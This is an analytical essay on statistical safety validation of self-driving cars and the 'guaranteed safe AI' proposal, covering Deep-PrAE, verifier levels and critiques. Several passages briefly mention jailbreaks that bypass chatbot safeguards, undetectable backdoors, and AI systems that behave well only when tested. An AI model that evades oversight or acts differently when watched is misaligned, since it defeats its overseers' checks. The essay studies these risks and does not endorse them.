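| Deep-PrAE | 32,044 | 5.33 | 118,370 | 14.26 |
| Deep-PrAE in batches | 40,231 | 2.49 | 199,372 | 9.54 |

The reference values are too rough to show that Deep IS is as close to perfectly accurate as it looks. The driving reference comes from a million naive runs. At about 2 crashes per 100,000 runs, that is only about 20 crashes, so the reference has a standard error of about 22%. At the estimated error rate for the traffic signs, a million naive runs would produce only about two errors.

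The traffic-sign test also breaks the group's own rule about dominating points. The team stopped the solver after it had found 100 of them in 72 hours, although they say the full number is much larger. In their theorem, missing dominating points cause the hidden undercount. There is also no reason to think that misreading a sign is monotone, since more noise on one pixel could correct an error as easily as cause one. The Deep-PrAE figures in the table were above the reference value, but the theory doesn't guarantee that for this problem.

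Mansur Arief, the first author of all three papers, wrote his 2023 dissertation on this work in Zhao's lab and later moved to Stanford. In the slides for a lecture, Arief (2025), *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, he says that the bound becomes loose as the number of inputs grows, that it may be hard to guarantee that the network's danger region contains the real one, and that Deep-PrAE is "not very useful" to someone who needs an accurate rate. He points to newer work that uses normalizing flows, networks that convert a complicated failure region into a simpler one, and diffusion models, which learn to generate failures directly. Normalizing flows resemble the mapping suggested in 2021, but the lecture doesn't give a certificate for either method. His research page, *Trustworthy AI*, lists another paper with Zhao, CERTIFY, as under review.

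### Guarantees from other groups

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, considered Deep-PrAE for a neural network that detects runways from an aircraft. They ruled it out because, they say, it needs a graded output and their system only passes or fails. This seems only half right. Deep-PrAE itself needs only crash and safe labels, but cross-entropy and multilevel splitting, the methods the Deep-PrAE paper suggests for the first stage, need a measure of how close each run came to failing.

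Their alternative fits a statistical model to the pass/fail results and uses it to choose each new test. It favours inputs where the model is uncertain, inputs near the edge of a failure region, and likely failures. It then applies importance sampling to the model, which takes far fewer resources to run than the real system. The team was using the method to supplement the US certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft, so it is closer to regulatory use than Deep-PrAE was in its published tests. But the runway study had only two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and the method is guaranteed to explore the whole range of inputs only as the number of tests grows without limit.

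Ray and Thakkar (2026) propose a stricter standard in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*. They argue that a certificate should be an interval that contains the true rate with a stated confidence after a finite number of runs, no matter when the tester stops. Rare-event methods usually report a single estimate, or an interval that is accurate only as the number of runs grows without limit. The stopping condition matters because testers often stop once the error looks small enough, as Zhao and his co-authors did in the lane-change study. The error looks small too early if the rare draws with large weights haven't turned up yet.

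Deep-PrAE's certificate doesn't meet this standard because it describes how the number of runs grows but doesn't give an interval for a particular test. A tester who knows all the dominating points can supply one. In the original example, with crashes only at 4 or above, no crash can have a weight of more than 0.00034. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, then gives 95% confidence after 10,000 runs that the true probability exceeds the estimate by no more than 0.41 in 100,000. This margin is 13% of the estimate, compared with a standard error of 2%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses inequalities of this kind to develop finite-sample guarantees for importance sampling.

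None of this helps with a kind of failure the tester has never seen. Ray and Thakkar address that by analyzing the program's code. Their tool, DiSE, uses a logic solver to prove that all inputs in a region behave the same way, and samples only the regions where the solver can't prove this. Until it has sampled one of those regions, it adds the region's entire probability to the margin of error. In one example, the solver proves that 99.43% of inputs are safe, and the tool samples only the remaining 0.57%, where each run is about 176 times as informative. But DiSE works on ordinary programs with whole-number inputs, and a large neural network that processes camera images is far beyond what it can handle.

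A tester with no access to the code and no reason to assume monotonicity can still use naive Monte Carlo, which samples from the real distribution and so cannot systematically miss a way of failing. In the two-sided example, 10,000 naive runs would typically produce two crashes, giving 95% confidence that the true probability is below 63 in 100,000. Unlike the precise-looking estimate of 3.17 in 100,000, this is a valid upper bound, though it is more than three times the true value of 19.1.

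## What does he carry over from cars to AI in general?

When Zhao speaks for himself about AI beyond cars, he mostly discusses other machines that act in the physical world. *Trustworthy autonomous Vehicles at a Large Scale, Safety, Generalization, and Social Good* (Zhao, 2024), the abstract of a lecture at Berkeley, covers assistant robots and emergency responders as well as self-driving cars. He suggests that a system facing an unforeseen kind of task with very little data might draw on outside knowledge such as laws, causal reasoning and large language models.

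He also uses language models as a testing tool. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Safe AI for Safe Streets*, the US Department of Transportation awarded Pittsburgh $1.3 million for a project with Zhao to find the city's most dangerous intersections. He planned to use language models to collect data and run simulations. He said this would let the team "be inclusive of rare events and vulnerable users". The CMU Safe AI Lab lists doctoral projects on robots for acute care and on causal reasoning in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. He does not discuss catastrophic risk from AI or how governments should regulate general-purpose models in any of these.

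Zhao and 16 other researchers signed a position paper that makes much broader claims. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of AI for safety-critical uses should have to give a quantitative guarantee that it is safe, and cites arguments that advanced AI could threaten human survival. David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the drafting, six others were core authors, and Zhao was one of nine contributing authors. The paper cites none of his papers. Its examples include self-driving cars and household robots, which match his own subjects, but it doesn't say who wrote them. His signature suggests that he supports the general approach, but individual sentences are not evidence of his personal views.

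### The three parts of a guarantee

A guaranteed safe AI system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification sets out which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

In the paper's self-driving example, the specification is a rulebook that ranks rules by priority, so avoiding a pedestrian might outrank staying in lane. The world model is a set of driving scenarios, with models of the car's other components, the other road users, the weather and people's preferences. Experts write some of these models, and others come from data. Outside those scenarios, the car must still obey a smaller set of core rules. While it drives, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions hold. If they don't,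 a backup system takes over, because a moving car can't simply switch itself off.

The example does not specify a verifier. Accelerated evaluation could serve as one, with the traffic model as the world model, a crash as the violation, and importance sampling to estimate how often crashes happen. But Zhao's traffic models are best fits to recorded driving, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want a conservative model. Their model can include a set of probability distributions, and the system must meet the specification under every one. For lane changes, two curves were hard to tell apart using ordinary data, even though their tail probabilities differ by a factor of 34. A conservative world model would include both, and the verifier would have to report the higher crash rate. This addresses a weakness in accelerated evaluation but makes the bound much looser.

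### Why they think tests are not enough

Zhao and Peng objected to road testing because crashes are rare and test miles were expensive. Dalrymple and colleagues add objections to testing that apply however many tests a developer runs. Testers can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker can also plant a backdoor that is practically undetectable without the trigger. And a capable enough system might recognise a test and behave well only during it, which isn't a concern with an ordinary braking system.

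Zhao and his coauthors accept a safety case built on experiments, theory or both. Redundancy can strengthen the experimental part. If a camera and a laser sensor each miss an object once in 10,000 times, and their errors are independent, both will miss it once in 100 million times. But heavy snow could make both sensors fail at once, so their independence needs its own evidence.

The paper's simplest example is a car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. According to the paper, its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles. But a car with that rate would pass the test 37% of the time (e^(−1)), and a car with twice that rate would pass 14% of the time. "Probably" is defensible in a weak sense, because if a tester considered all failure rates equally likely beforehand, a clean million miles would leave a 63% chance that the true rate is below one in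 a million. For 95% confidence, the car would need about 3 million miles. Even a proven rate of one per million would be 67 times the human rate of fatal crashes used in the 200-million-mile calculation. The paper does warn that the inference holds only if conditions stay the same, and that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them.

### Where Zhao's methods fall on the verifier scale

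Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels and say that only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. The paper doesn't rank Deep-PrAE or the other methods in the last column, so those examples are inferences from its definitions.

| Level | What the verifier provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests | Difficult scenarios that engineers pick by judgement |
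| 2 | A standard set of tests | Euro NCAP's test matrix |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen details | Random cut-ins |
| 4 | An automated search that adapts to the system's responses | The cyclist generator in *Learning to Collide* |
| 5 | A search that also uses the system's internal states | |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever | Naive Monte Carlo, Deep IS |
| 7 | Level 6 coverage, guided by internal states | |
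| 8 | Level 7, plus a measure of what a finite run has not covered | DiSE, for ordinary programs |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero | Deep-PrAE, if its assumptions hold |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check | |

Deep-PrAE belongs near level 9 if the tester knows the input distribution and orthogonal monotonicity holds, although sampling adds a small chance of error. Without monotonicity it doesn't reach level 6, because its final stage never runs the car and so can't find failures that the network missed. Deep IS reaches level 6 without monotonicity, since it runs the real system and can, in principle, draw any input.

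The scale is also a poor fit for statistical methods, because most of it measures how many inputs a verifier has covered. Naive Monte Carlo covers a tiny share of them in any real test, yet it gives a valid upper bound on the failure probability with, say, 95% confidence. The description of level 9 is unclear about whether "sound" means that the bound can never be wrong, which would rule out every sampling method, or whether 99.9% confidence is enough, in which case naive Monte Carlo qualifies whenever the tester can sample from the real distribution.

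### Proofs about black boxes

In the 2021 paper on Deep-PrAE, Arief and colleagues, including Zhao, said that formal verification has trouble with black-box or complex models. Nobody can list every way such a system might fail, or follow every path its behaviour might take. In 2024, Zhao signed a paper calling for proofs or sound bounds.

The two positions are closer than they look. Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper bound on the probability of harm in place of a proof that harm is impossible. Where that bound can't be established, their definition allows an estimated bound that converges as the verifier does more computation. Deep-PrAE is also designed to give an upper bound, and part of it is already formal, since a solver searches the substitute network exactly.

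Their verifier can also check each output before it takes effect, without having to analyse the learned system. To prove that a planned path stays clear of every pedestrian in the world model, a verifier needs the path and the model, but not an explanation of why the network produced that path. The paper itself says that formal proofs are hard to produce even for fairly simple programs.

The remaining difference is over how much assurance is enough. The definition admits guarantees that hold only in the limit, but the authors want level 8 or above for strong assurance. Zhao's published methods don't reach that level for a learned system with no known structure. The 2021 papers explain why the 2024 paper's goal is hard to reach.

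### Which lessons transfer

Zhao's methods suit traffic because engineers can record how often cars cut in, and everyone agrees on what a crash is. With a general-purpose assistant, engineers can't record how often risky situations arise in the same way, and people don't all agree on what counts as a failure.

Suppose one request in a billion would get dangerous instructions out of an assistant. That rate might be reassuring if requests were random, but someone who wants the instructions will search for wording that works, reuse it and share it. The failure rate then depends on the attackers' skill, which recordings of ordinary use can't measure. The way people use the assistant also changes over time, and Dalrymple and colleagues tell designers to assume that powerful AI will create situations unlike anything in its test data.

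Harm is harder to define than a crash. The paper's appendix defines an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and another action would have led to a better one. Whether an action counts as harmful can therefore depend on the default. Suppose an assistant gives medical advice that is better than none but worse than a doctor's. The advice is harmful if the default is seeing a doctor, but not if it is getting no advice.

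Deep-PrAE's guarantee is unlikely to transfer either, because one written request is not, in any obvious sense, a more extreme version of another. Household robots fall somewhere in between, because hitting a person is as clear a failure as a car crash, but homes are less standardised than roads.

Some of the more general lessons do apply to assistants. A precise-looking estimate can miss a whole kind of failure, a search for failures doesn't give a failure rate, and results for one version may not hold for the next. On the last point, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their approach would take less work over time, because developers have to repeat tests for every new system but could reuse specifications and verification tools.

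### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only bugs in the code. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing, so perfect code would still leave about 80%. He also treats self-driving cars as a test case. Companies have spent heavily on them and have every reason to want a proof that the cars won't crash, but no car comes with such a proof.

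Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, since the specification can itself set an acceptable probability of harm. Nora Ammann, another contributing author, gives a fuller answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She says a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may be right that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if it can't predict the temperature, and that limit may be all a proof needs. She adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit.

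Her reply shows that a useful model doesn't have to be complete, but this point is harder to apply to traffic. On a two-lane road, any oncoming car could swerve across the line. If the model allows for this at every moment, nobody can prove that it is safe for a car to use the road, but a model that rules it out is wrong. A useful guarantee therefore needs a probability for swerving, which brings back the problem of estimating rare events.

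Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how modelling errors weaken a safety proof. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. At 30 mph, a model that updates ten times a second takes 1,200 steps per mile. To guarantee no more than 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, ε would have to be below about 1 in 80 billion. This is a worst case, since most modelling errors wouldn't kill anyone. But showing that the deadly ones are rare enough is the same kind of problem Zhao has worked on since his thesis.

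Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, raises two further objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for today's verification tools. He also thinks that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which threats to worry about and why.

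Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's core authors, answered the point about size in a comment on Ammann's post. He agrees that verifying the largest networks directly is impractical. In his scheme, the AI supplies a proof with each proposed action, and a simple gatekeeper program checks the proof before allowing the action. Ammann describes a version that would suit a car. An advanced controller drives while a simpler one stands by, and the verifier checks only that the simpler one could still recover after the next two steps, for example by braking to a stop. If it couldn't, the simpler controller takes over immediately. The proof is short and doesn't involve the network's parameters, but it still relies on the sensors, so the check will pass if they miss a pedestrian.

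The critics also attack a proposal by Omohundro and Max Tegmark for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. Omohundro replies that the machine only needs to check a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. That is much easier to prove, but the board still has to decide which sequences are safe.

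Hatfield-Dodds's most damaging criticism, made in his own comment on Ammann's post, is that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite powerful general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann largely accepts that the approach is limited in scope. She doesn't think it will produce safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and critical software, and argues that many narrow applications could together remove a lot of risk. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the approach works best in domains like Zhao's, where engineers already understand the physics and can say what counts as failure.

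### Progress by late 2026

Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" because nobody had demonstrated it. Another commenter thought this unfair to a paper less than a year old. Much depended on whether AI could take over writing proofs, and Dickson had predicted in 2024 that AI would not help much until it was too late.

He was too pessimistic about writing proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

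The following month, Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, applied the same ability to software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries belong to a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding programs large numbers of automatically generated inputs. On the 2024 paper's scale, fuzzing is level 4 or 5, and a proof that covers every permitted input is level 9.

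These proofs have the three parts that guaranteed safe AI requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the specification is that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The world model is a mathematical description of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes. They don't show that the programs give correct answers, and a real computer could still fail in ways the description leaves out.

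This is good evidence that the verifier is no longer the main obstacle for ordinary software. It is much weaker evidence about self-driving cars, because processors are designed to follow written rules that can be copied into a world model, and no such rules describe how other drivers behave.

Research on world models for learned systems is less advanced. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that improve their world model and check their own behaviour against it as they learn. At any time, the verifier could issue a certificate covering both the agent's safety and the quality of the model. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more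 data. This is a research agenda, not a working system. Delgrange says that existing methods for verifying agents as they learn need an accurate model of the dangers in advance, need exact knowledge of how the environment behaves, or don't work at large scale.

A world model can also be accurate on average but unsafe. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that planning software tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model judges 999 of a car's 1,000 possible manoeuvres correctly but wrongly rates the last one as the best. It would be 99.9% accurate on random manoeuvres, but a planner that picks the highest-rated manoeuvre would always choose the misjudged one.
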